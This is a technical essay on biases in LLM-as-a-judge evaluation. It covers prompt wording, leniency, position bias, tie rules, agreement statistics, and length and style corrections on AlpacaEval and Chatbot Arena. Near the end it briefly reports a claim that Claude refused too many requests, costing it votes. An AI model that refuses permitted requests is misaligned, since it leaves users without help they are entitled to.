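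Some of the advantage of pointwise scores may come from their coarseness. When a scale gives both answers a 7, it hides a 0.2-point preference for one answer's tone, but also a real 0.2-point difference in quality. Allowing a pairwise judge to declare a tie would offer similar protection. The comparison therefore supports blaming the task where a forced choice turns a negligible difference into a full win, but it is weaker evidence about which format better detects small differences in quality.

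Scoring answers one at a time also creates new ways for the prompt to influence the result. The scoring-bias study kept each question and answer fixed and changed how the prompt presented the five score levels. Its baseline prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5 and included no sample answer. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human scores.

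| Judge | Levels from 5 to 1 | Levels in random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Full-mark sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |

Listing the levels in reverse order doesn't change their meanings, but it changed at least a fifth of every judge's scores. Most changes were small. GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.29 points overall, and by about 1.2 points among the scores that changed. The judges' temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero, but the study doesn't report scores from repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the changes may still be noise.

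The changes usually had little effect on agreement with human scores. GPT-4o's rank correlation with those scores was 0.567 at baseline, 0.584 with the levels reversed and 0.595 with the levels in random order. A likely reason is that many answers fall between two levels. If an answer could reasonably receive a 3 or a 4, a small change in the prompt may determine which one it gets, without making the score clearly better or worse.

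A change of score should not automatically count as a bias. Giving the judge a full-mark sample answer changed more scores than any other edit for four of the five judges, but many of the changes were evidently corrections. A good sample answer, unlike a Roman numeral, gives the judge relevant information. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.605 when it had such an answer and took the majority of three runs.

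### Instructions that change what counts as correct

A longer prompt may change the standard a judge applies without much effect on its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared three prompts: a basic instruction, a short version with examples, and a long version with detailed rules, steps and more examples. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes, meaning wrong answers it accepts, whereas the earlier definition was the judge's total minus the true total.

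The table gives their results, with the counts of each kind of error calculated from their totals. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts. The last column shows how much the judges overstated the share of correct answers.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | False passes | False rejections | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 | 2.1 points |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 | 1.5 points |
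| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 | 0.2 points |

Leniency fell mainly because false rejections tripled, while false passes fell by a quarter. The long prompt was the least accurate on individual answers but gave the best estimate of how many were correct, because its two kinds of error almost cancelled out.

Some of the additional rejections may not be mistakes, because the long prompt changes what the judge is asked to assess. It tells the judge to check that the reasoning is sound even when the final answer matches the reference, and to fail the whole response for one critical error. If a response reaches the correct number through two mistakes that cancel out, a judge could reasonably pass it when told to check the answer and fail it under the longer instructions. The study uses the same correct label under both sets of instructions, so it must count one of these verdicts as an error.

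### Criteria on which careful people disagree

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the same ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. People agreed more about sentiment than toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 against 0.68). Like Cohen's kappa, this statistic corrects agreement for chance, but it also works with many raters and with scales. The judges were also steadier on sentiment. A change in the scale, prompt or model moved the average rating by more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in 3% of comparisons for sentiment and 28% for toxicity.

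The scale from −3 to 3 caused much of the difference. A harmless sentence should receive −3 for toxicity on this scale, but 0 looks like the natural score for a neutral sentence. If a judge gives a remark about the weather 0, that score becomes 4, or "moderately toxic", when converted to the usual scale from 1 to 7. Sentiment does not have this problem because its neutral point is in the middle of the scale. Detailed prompts reduced the error. With this scale excluded, 18% of toxicity judges still differed from the human average by more than 0.2 points, compared with 1% of sentiment judges on all scales.

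The form of the task may therefore matter more when human agreement is lower, although two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. Lower agreement also raises doubts about using the human average as a standard. If careful people read a criterion differently, a judge whose scores differ from the average may be applying a reasonable interpretation.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that asking people to choose a single rating hides cases where more than one is reasonable. For example, 100 people might be asked whether a reply is rude. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 would accept either. If 30 of this last group choose "yes" when forced to pick, "yes" wins 70 to 30. If only five do, "no" wins 55 to 45, even though nobody has changed their mind about what is reasonable.

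A judge can be marked wrong on such an item for giving an answer that 60 of the 100 people would accept. A judge that settles every doubtful case by tone may also look accurate if the human raters happened to do the same. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges with forced choices could select one that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected by asking people for every reasonable rating.

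If both verdicts are reasonable, a bias test can show that a cue changed a judge's verdict, but not that the new verdict is wrong. The cue's effect is still a bias, and it can favour one candidate across many such items.

### Judges that differ on the same task

One objection to blaming the task is that judges respond differently to identical tasks. In the study of 60 designs, 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false passes, compared with 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Changing the model moved leniency by an average of 23 points, while changing the prompt's level of detail moved it by 18. The long prompt barely changed Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency, from 97.4% to 96.8%, but reduced DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 82.6% to 28.9%.

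The regressions by Shi and colleagues support the same conclusion. After they accounted for the judge, the quality gap and the other variables, the task category added too little to remain in their model of consistency on DevBench. But a category such as "faithfulness of a diagram" contains both easy and difficult comparisons, so this is only weak evidence about difficulty.

Those who blame the task can reply that the same judge also differs greatly between tasks. In an additional test by Shi and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout picked the same answer in both orders on 79% of MT-Bench pairs but only 12% of DevBench pairs. In nearly all the other DevBench pairs, it chose whichever answer came second. It gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so noise cannot explain the drop. Yet Qwen2.5-72B was consistent on 81% of the same DevBench pairs, so the task was possible to judge.

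Task design can change which judge looks best. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale for rating toxicity, six of the ten models ranked first at least once. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four combinations and ninth in two. Many models performed almost equally, so small changes could easily reorder them.

The objection refutes the claim that the task alone causes the bias. It is consistent with the weaker claim that a cue matters more when the judge has less to decide by, because how much it has to decide by also depends on its own abilities. In the interest question, a judge that can do the calculation has a high value of a without help, and one that cannot has a low value. A correct reference should bring the two values closer together, which fits the narrow range of accuracy among the 60 designs. But it does not remove every difference between judges, since Gemini 3.7 Flash remained lenient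 under every prompt.

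## How each kind of bias changes win rates, ratings and rankings

How a bias affects a ranking depends mainly on whether the judge's errors affect every candidate equally. A bias that changes only a few verdicts can reverse a ranking, even though one that changes many can leave it intact.

### Errors that fall equally on every candidate

Suppose a candidate deserves to win a share p of its comparisons with some opponent. The judge recognises a share s of those true wins and a share t of the true losses, so it wrongly credits the candidate with the remaining 1 − t of the losses. Without ties, the observed win rate is

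w = s · p + (1 − t)(1 − p).

In 100 comparisons with p = 0.60 and s = t = 0.80, the judge correctly counts 48 of the 60 true wins but also counts 8 of the 40 true losses as wins, so it reports a win rate of 0.56. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it also holds for win rates when human preference is treated as the truth.

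When s and t are equal, the formula simplifies to

w − ½ = (2s − 1)(p − ½).

Each win rate's distance from 0.50 shrinks by the same factor, here 0.6. True win rates of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 become 0.74, 0.56 and 0.50, so the candidates keep their order. The strongest candidate's rating lead over its opponent falls from 382 points to 182.

This compression shrinks the lead from 10 points to 6, but the random error of a win rate stays about the same, so detecting the lead takes roughly 2.8 times as many comparisons. The ranking also stays in the correct order only while s + t is above 1. Below that, the judge is wrong more often than right and the ranking reverses. The open-weight judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested were slightly below this level on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

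### Errors that depend on the candidate

A judge is unlikely to have the same error rates for every candidate if one candidate writes in a style that the judge rewards. The judge will recognise more of that candidate's true wins and fewer of its true losses. In this made-up example, two candidates face the same opponent.

| Candidate | True win rate (p) | True wins recognised (s) | True losses recognised (t) | Observed win rate (w) |
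|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Polished style | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The plain candidate is 5 points better but appears 12 points worse. Checking overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the judge is right in 81% of the plain candidate's comparisons and 83% of the polished candidate's.

Collecting more data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 100 comparisons per candidate, the 95% interval for the plain candidate's observed lead is about −25 to +2 points, which doesn't establish which candidate is ahead. With 1,000 comparisons, the interval is −16 to −7, which puts the plain candidate behind even though its true lead is +5.

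Fiedler found a real reversal of this kind. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Scored against the benchmark's known answers, Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 percentage points. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma 3 was 12.7 points behind, and when Gemma 4 31B judged them, it was 11.5 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. Gemma 4 31B belongs to Gemma 3's family, so self-preference cannot explain the result.

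Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is s + t − 1 and equals 0 for a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A large difference in J between candidates is a useful warning, but Fiedler cautions that a small one does not make a comparison safe. In the made-up example, J is 0.65 for both candidates and the ranking still reverses, so an evaluator has to compare s and t separately. An evaluator who knows s and t for each candidate can invert the formula to recover p, but applying one candidate's error rates to another can make the comparison worse.

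*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a larger test, in which five judges read 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems, each with a human vote. Every judge saw each battle in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. The table compares the judges with the human voters. Kendall's τ is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column covers the 23 pairs in which the human votes gave one system a clear lead, and counts those where samples of up to 100 judge verdicts did not reliably favour that system.

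| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's τ | System pairs in the opposite order (of 36) | Clear pairs not recovered (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the systems almost as the voters did, as the formula predicts when errors are spread fairly evenly. Luna's ranking was almost unrelated to the voters', partly because Luna favoured Anthropic's systems far more than they did.

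The rankings alone cannot establish that the errors were systematic. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates but random disagreements, and all five observed values of τ fell within the simulated range. Nine systems are too few to distinguish systematic errors from random ones this way. The comparison also uses Arena voters' taste as the standard, so a low τ does not by itself mean that a judge is wrong.

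### How much a cue adds to a rating

Bradley–Terry ratings make the effect of a cue easy to state, because a constant advantage becomes a constant number of points. If two candidates have strengths θ_X and θ_Y on the logit scale, the scale of log-odds, and X's answers carry a cue worth c, then

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_X − θ_Y + c)).

One logit equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 rating points. A cue that adds 0.3 logits therefore raises a model's rating by 52 points and its win rate in an even match from 50% to 57%. If X's true rating is 1020 and Y's is 1000, adding the cue to Y's answers raises Y's measured rating to 1052 and ranks it above X.

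The same 52 points change a win rate less when the candidates are unevenly matched. A candidate that already wins 90% of its comparisons rises to only 92.4%. The advantage disappears when both candidates use the cue equally, so once every model uses it to the same degree, it stops affecting the ranking even if the judge still rewards it.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimated such terms from GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other rows convert the paper's estimates.

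| Advantage | Logits | Even match becomes | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example cue | 0.30 | 57% | 52 |
| One standard deviation of extra length | 0.163 | 54% | 28 |
| Second position | 0.165 | 54% | 29 |
| Same family as the judge | 0.411 | 60% | 71 |

The length estimate has a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268, or 10 to 47 points. The printed interval for position runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. The +0.076 is probably a misprint for −0.076, because the interval would then be centred on the estimate, as the length interval is.

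The family estimate has no uncertainty interval and deserves the least weight. When all the verdicts come from one family's judge, a statistical fit cannot separate the judge's preference for that family's candidates from a real difference in quality. Katoch and colleagues also report that their correction moved candidates from the provider's family up, although removing an unfair advantage should move them down. Their corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.80, so they disagreed on a tenth of the model pairs, but this does not show that the corrected order is right.

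Some leaderboards estimate the effects of length or style from their own data and subtract them. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a Bayesian version of this method, which can also simulate how much graders would agree without the estimated biases.

A cue's effect can be much larger than 0.3. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a test in which judges compared 200 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one also carried source labels and other citation-like text. GPT-5.5 picked the answer with the added text 85.8% of the time. Between two equal candidates, that preference would create a rating gap of at least 312 points.

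Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the cited answer in 50.9% of cases, but the judges could also declare a tie, so this figure alone doesn't show whether it favored cited answers. If all its other verdicts were ties, the cited answers would have a win rate of 75%, with each tie counted as half a win, and a rating advantage of 195 points. If they were all losses, the advantage would be only 6 points.

### Fixed order, random order and order swaps

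Which candidate gains from position bias depends on the evaluator's procedure. Suppose the better of two candidates has a true advantage of 1 logit, so an unbiased judge would pick it 73% of the time. If the actual judge adds 1 logit to whichever answer comes first, it picks the better candidate 88% of the time when that candidate's answer comes first and 50% when it comes second.

| Procedure | Reported win rate | Rating lead |
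|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge | 73% | 174 |
| Better candidate always first | 88% | 347 |
| Better candidate always second | 50% | 0 |
| Random order | 69% on average | 139 |
| Both orders, conflicts count as half a win | 69% | 139 |
| Both orders, conflicts dropped | 88% | 347 |

A fixed order can double the better candidate's lead or erase it. Random order gives that candidate a 69% win rate on average, but the result of any one evaluation still depends on how often it happens to come first. If it comes first on 60 of 100 questions, its expected win rate is 73%, and if it comes first on 40, the expected rate is 65%. Judging each pair in both orders removes this variation because each candidate comes first exactly half the time.

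Neither method restores the true win rate of 73%. Moving from second place to first raises the logit from 0 to 2 and the win rate from 50% to 88%. The 50% is further from the true rate than the 88% is, so the average is too close to 50%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive the size of this compression for nearly equal candidates. Let D be the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first answer minus the share on which it picks the second. Averaging over both orders multiplies small leads, measured in logits, by about

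1 − D².

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so small leads shrink to 36% of their true size. A real lead of 50 rating points would appear as 18.

When one judge compares every pair of candidates in both orders, the candidates still keep their ranking, because a larger true advantage always produces a larger average. The compression causes more trouble when an evaluator combines several judges and gives more weight to the ones that seem most sensitive to quality. A judge with a strong position bias looks insensitive even after an order swap. On the UltraFeedback data, Mixtral 8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity when Liu and colleagues left position out of their model, and 15th when they included it. An evaluator who discarded the three least sensitive judges would therefore have dropped Mixtral only when position was left out.

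Liu and colleagues also checked the formula on 15 judges and found that predicted and observed compression had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker support than it seems, because when orders are balanced and leads are small, adding a position term to a logistic fit raises the fitted sensitivity by roughly the predicted factor, whatever produced the verdicts. Better evidence is that including position reduced the prediction error (log loss) on held-out verdicts by 14% to 23% across four datasets.

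An unbalanced answer order can change how models rank. In the MT-Bench data that Liu and colleagues analysed, claude-v1 ranked first when the ranking model omitted answer position, and GPT-4 ranked first when position was included. The ranking that included position matched one based on 1,689 human votes. In the MT-Bench data that Katoch and colleagues analysed, claude-v1's answers appeared second far more often than first, and GPT-4, as judge, slightly favoured second answers. A similar imbalance may explain the change of leader in Liu and colleagues' data, although the two studies used different sets of verdicts.

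An estimate of position bias from one task may be badly wrong for another. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates position effects of −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the second answer. If these are logits, they would shrink small leads to more than 99% of their true size for DeepSeek, 92% for GPT-4o mini and 32% for Haiku. Yet Haiku was consistent on 83% of battles in the study by Han and Kim, which would be hard to reconcile with so strong an effect unless one answer was clearly better in most of those battles.

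### What counting conflicts as ties does

If the judge must pick a winner each time, counting a pair with conflicting verdicts as half a win for each candidate gives the same win rate as averaging the two orders. In the example with a 1-logit advantage, if the noise in the two readings is independent, the better candidate wins both orders in 44% of pairs, loses both in 6% and splits the other 50%. Counting half of the split pairs as wins gives it a win rate of 44% + 25% = 69%.

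Dropping the conflicts gives a win rate of 44 / (44 + 6) = 88%. The log-odds of winning both orders rather than losing both are (1 + 1) + (1 − 1) = 2, so the position effect cancels but the true advantage counts twice. A report could give the candidate's win rate as 44%, 69% or 88% from the same verdicts, depending on how it treats conflicts.

The tie rule can also change the order of candidates. Suppose X wins 30 pairs, loses 10 and has 60 conflicts, while Y wins 62, loses 28 and has 10 conflicts. Y leads by 67% to 60% if each conflict counts as half a win, but X leads by 75% to 69% if conflicts are dropped.

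Han and Kim's rule compresses scores further when the judge can declare a tie. If a candidate wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging would give it three quarters of a win, but their rule gives it half.

Some conflicts come from ordinary noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated the same comparisons ten times and reports that verdicts flipped about 3% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a flip means a departure from the judge's usual verdict, noise at these rates could cause conflicts in up to about 6% of Haiku's pairs and 15% of Gemini's, even without position bias.

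Ties can hide real differences too. Zhao, Wang and Chen found that instructions to ignore citations stopped judges from favouring cited answers. But the stricter versions also made judges declare ties between answers that human annotators had clearly told apart. Each of these ties pulls a win rate towards 50%. If a candidate deserves to win 70% of its comparisons and the judge calls half of them ties at random, its win rate falls to 60%.

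### Easy questions, close questions and lenient judges

The choice of questions affects a rating even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose one candidate beats another 90% of the time on questions that separate them clearly and 55% of the time on close ones. The table shows the stronger candidate's lead for different mixes of the two, with an unbiased judge and with a judge that gives the weaker candidate a 0.3-logit bonus for a cue in its answers.

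| Share of close questions | Win rate, unbiased | Win rate, with cue | Rating lead, unbiased | Rating lead, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 79% | 275 | 231 |
| 50% | 73% | 67% | 168 | 125 |
| 80% | 62% | 55% | 85 | 38 |
| 100% | 55% | 48% | 35 | −17 |

The cue takes 43 to 52 points from the better candidate in every row, but it changes who wins only when all the questions are close. A benchmark designed to separate strong models, whose answers are often similar, is therefore more vulnerable to the cue than one that compares strong models with weak ones. The table also assumes that the cue has the same weight on every question. If judges rely on cues more when they find a question difficult, the order would reverse with fewer close questions.

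How a task presents its answers can also change how much an order swap compresses the scores. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, ran eight judges in both orders. On average, 28.9% of verdicts failed the swap test when the answers labelled the advertising and 33.9% when they did not. A candidate's lead could therefore look smaller on the unlabelled version even if its true advantage were the same.

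For pass rates, p is the share of answers that are correct, s is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and 1 − t is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Unequal values of s and t mean that the judge favours one of the two candidates in a pairwise comparison, but in pointwise marking they can simply mean that it is lenient or strict with all candidates.

If a lenient judge passes 98% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a candidate that is right half the time gets a pass rate of 59%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 90.2%. Leniency helps the weaker candidate more because it has more wrong answers to pass. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 31. Leniency can also affect decisions that don't involve a ranking. With the same judge, a model that is right 77% of the time would just clear a release threshold of 80%.

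A judge can overstate one candidate's accuracy and understate another's without treating them differently. The two kinds of error cancel when the true pass rate is

p* = (1 − t) / (2 − s − t).

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates a candidate's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is higher. A judge that passes every answer gives every candidate a measured accuracy of 100%.

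Leniency can reverse a ranking when different judges mark different candidates. Suppose a neutral judge would pass 73% of X's answers and 69% of Y's. A strict judge that subtracts half a logit would pass 62% of X's answers, while a lenient one that adds half a logit would pass 79% of Y's. To prevent this, Katoch and colleagues include a severity term for each judge in their model of pointwise scores.

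### Why raw agreement and kappa differ so much

Measures of the judge itself can mislead in similar ways. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points, a gap too large to come from chance agreement alone. To explain the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, about double the one third they assume.

Ties can produce a gap of this size, because the raw agreement leaves them out and the kappa appears to include them. Suppose humans prefer A in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer B in 40 and call 20 a tie. A judge that never declares a tie agrees with the humans on 68 of the 80 decided comparisons and splits the 20 ties equally between A and B.

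| Comparisons included | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 without ties | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All 100 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The raw agreement in the first row and the kappa in the second differ by 38 points, close to the average gap of 38.6 that Norman and colleagues report. Only 15 of those points come from correcting for chance, and the other 23 come from changing which comparisons are included.

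Their other benchmarks fit this explanation. With two equally common labels and no ties, kappa equals twice the raw agreement, minus 1, so GPT-4o's raw agreement of 0.883 on RewardBench would give a kappa of 0.77, close to the reported 0.745. Higher agreement and the absence of ties are enough to explain the smaller gap on RewardBench, which Norman and colleagues attribute to imbalanced labels.

A similar mismatch may affect the human figures in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025). On MT-Bench, raw agreement is 0.827 and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.478 among the human judges, compared with 0.671 and 0.396 between GPT-4 and the humans. If alpha is treated like kappa, these figures imply a chance agreement of 0.67 among the humans but only 0.46 between GPT-4 and the humans. The human agreement figure probably leaves out ties, which would make GPT-4 look further below the human level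 than it is.

In other cases, the correction for chance is enough to explain the gap between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. These imply a chance agreement of 0.51, about what two equally common labels would give. The same review describes one set of judge verdicts that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%.

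Kappa can also be very low when raters agree on almost everything. Zhao, Wang and Chen had two annotators check 200 pairs. The annotators agreed on 92% of them, with both calling 183 pairs equivalent. If their 16 disagreements split evenly, chance agreement is 0.914 and kappa is only about 0.07. Zhao, Wang and Chen therefore report a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half, which gives 0.84. Neither value is strong evidence of whether the annotators could recognise pairs that were not equivalent, because the sample contained so few.

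Ties also partly explain the low kappas in Han and Kim's study. Han and Kim removed battles that voters had called a tie but let the judges declare ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. If voters and judges picked each side equally often, Flash-Lite's kappa of 0.30 corresponds to about 70% agreement on the battles where it picked a winner.

### Distortions and their warning signs

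| Level | Source | Distortion | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Equal errors on all candidates | Leads shrink but the order survives | s and t are below 1 and similar for every candidate |
| Judge | Position bias with a fixed or unbalanced order | The candidate in the favoured position gains | Reversing the order changes the win rate |
| Judge | Position bias with an order swap | Small leads shrink by about 1 − D² | Conflicts between orders exceed those from repetition |
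| Judge | Leniency | Pass rates rise, most of all for weak candidates | The judge passes many wrong answers and rejects few correct ones |
| Candidate | A rewarded cue | The rating rises by a roughly constant amount and close ranks can reverse | s is higher and t lower for one candidate, or editing the cue changes verdicts |
| Task | Many close questions | A small cue can decide the order | Close and easy questions give different rankings |
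| Task | Treatment of ties | Leads shrink or grow | Counting ties as half and dropping them give different rankings |
| Task | Tied or very uneven human labels | Raw agreement and kappa diverge | The gap implies an implausible level of chance agreement |

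## Whether a preference for long or well-formatted answers is an error

Subtracting the effect of length from a rating makes the rating more accurate only if the extra words did not improve the answers. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. A short answer says to blot the stain and soak the shirt in cold water with detergent. A longer one adds 30 words warning that a hot dryer can set the stain, and another adds 30 words about how popular red wine is. Both additions are the same length, so word count cannot be used to determine whether a judge that prefers a longer answer is rewarding useful advice or padding.

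On one view, evaluations should remove the effects of length and formatting, because two answers with the same content deserve the same score and rewarding bold headings only gives developers a reason to add them. On the opposing view, people also like fuller and better organised answers, often for good reason, so removing these effects ignores part of what makes an answer good. For example, a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow even if the words stay the same.

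### Companion or means

Length can accompany quality without contributing to it. A strong model might write longer answers than a weak one but win just as often with shorter ones. An answer can also need extra length to be better, as when it adds the warning about the dryer. Longer answers win more often in both cases, and also when the judge simply likes length.

The formula used earlier shows why this is a problem for any correction. A judge picks X over Y when a · ΔQ + β · ΔZ > 0, where ΔQ is X's lead in quality and ΔZ is now its lead in length. Suppose quality rises by κ on average with each unit of length, for whatever reason. A regression that includes length but not quality then estimates roughly

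β + a · κ.

The regression coefficient on length is β + aκ, where β is bias and aκ reflects quality. If β is 0.10, a is 1 and κ is 0.15, the coefficient is 0.25, and subtracting all of it removes more quality (0.15) than bias (0.10). If β is −0.15 and the other values stay the same, the coefficient is zero even though the judge penalises length.

Giving each model its own strength term removes the part of κ that arises because strong models write more in general, but not the part that arises when a model writes more on questions it can answer more fully.

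### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents an early correction of this kind. AlpacaEval compares a candidate's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the candidate's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the candidate's win rate.

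AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because human raters showed similar length preferences, but the leaderboard was easy to game. Telling the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For candidate m, baseline b and instruction x, the log-odds that the candidate wins are

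(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the difference in overall strength. In the second, ΔL is how much longer the candidate's answer is, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m is how strongly the verdicts on this candidate vary with length. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word counts for less. The last term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline.

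Dubois and colleagues compute the adjusted win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting win probabilities over all instructions. Suppose the other two terms add up to −0.4, φ_m is 0.8 and the candidate's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives a win probability of 55%. Without the length term, the probability is 40%.

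After the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

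Arena's human voters also tend to favour longer answers, so a closer match with their ranking after correcting for length suggests that the judge rewarded length more than they did. It doesn't show that people were wrong to reward length, or that the effect of length should be removed entirely.

Dubois and colleagues also showed that the length term can pick up differences in quality. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the short answers lost and the long ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and produced an adjusted win rate of 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ_m reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A model whose answers are naturally shorter on questions it handles poorly could gain in the same way, though probably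 by much less.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The group that ran Chatbot Arena soon applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The last three are counted from markdown, the plain-text symbols that chat websites display as formatting. For answers A and B with feature values f_A and f_B, the difference is

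Z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

which LMSYS then normalises. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. Each feature has a coefficient γ, and the probability that A wins becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁Z₁ + … + γ₄Z₄)).

The strengths θ, fitted together with the coefficients, give the style-controlled ranking.

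| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Human voters, like machine judges, prefer long answers, with a length coefficient of 0.249. If the normalised features have a standard deviation of 1, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win 56% of votes in an otherwise even match. The human coefficient is larger than the 0.163 that Katoch and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, although the two estimates may use different measures of length.

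The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the model also includes length, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. The coefficient for length might similarly fall if the model included a measure of correctness or completeness.

The table shows how the controls changed some models' overall ranks. Several models can share a rank.

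| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length did, even though the formatting coefficients are small. A model's shift depends on both the coefficients and how much its style differs from its opponents'. LMSYS wrote in its summary that Llama 3.1 405B rises substantially, but with controls for both length and formatting, the model stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

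Some of these corrections may raise certain models' scores too much. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes GPT-4o-mini's success partly to its lists and line breaks, but also to Claude refusing too many requests. Refusals are usually short. If voters rejected them for being unhelpful, the length term could wrongly attribute some of those losses to length and raise Claude's score.

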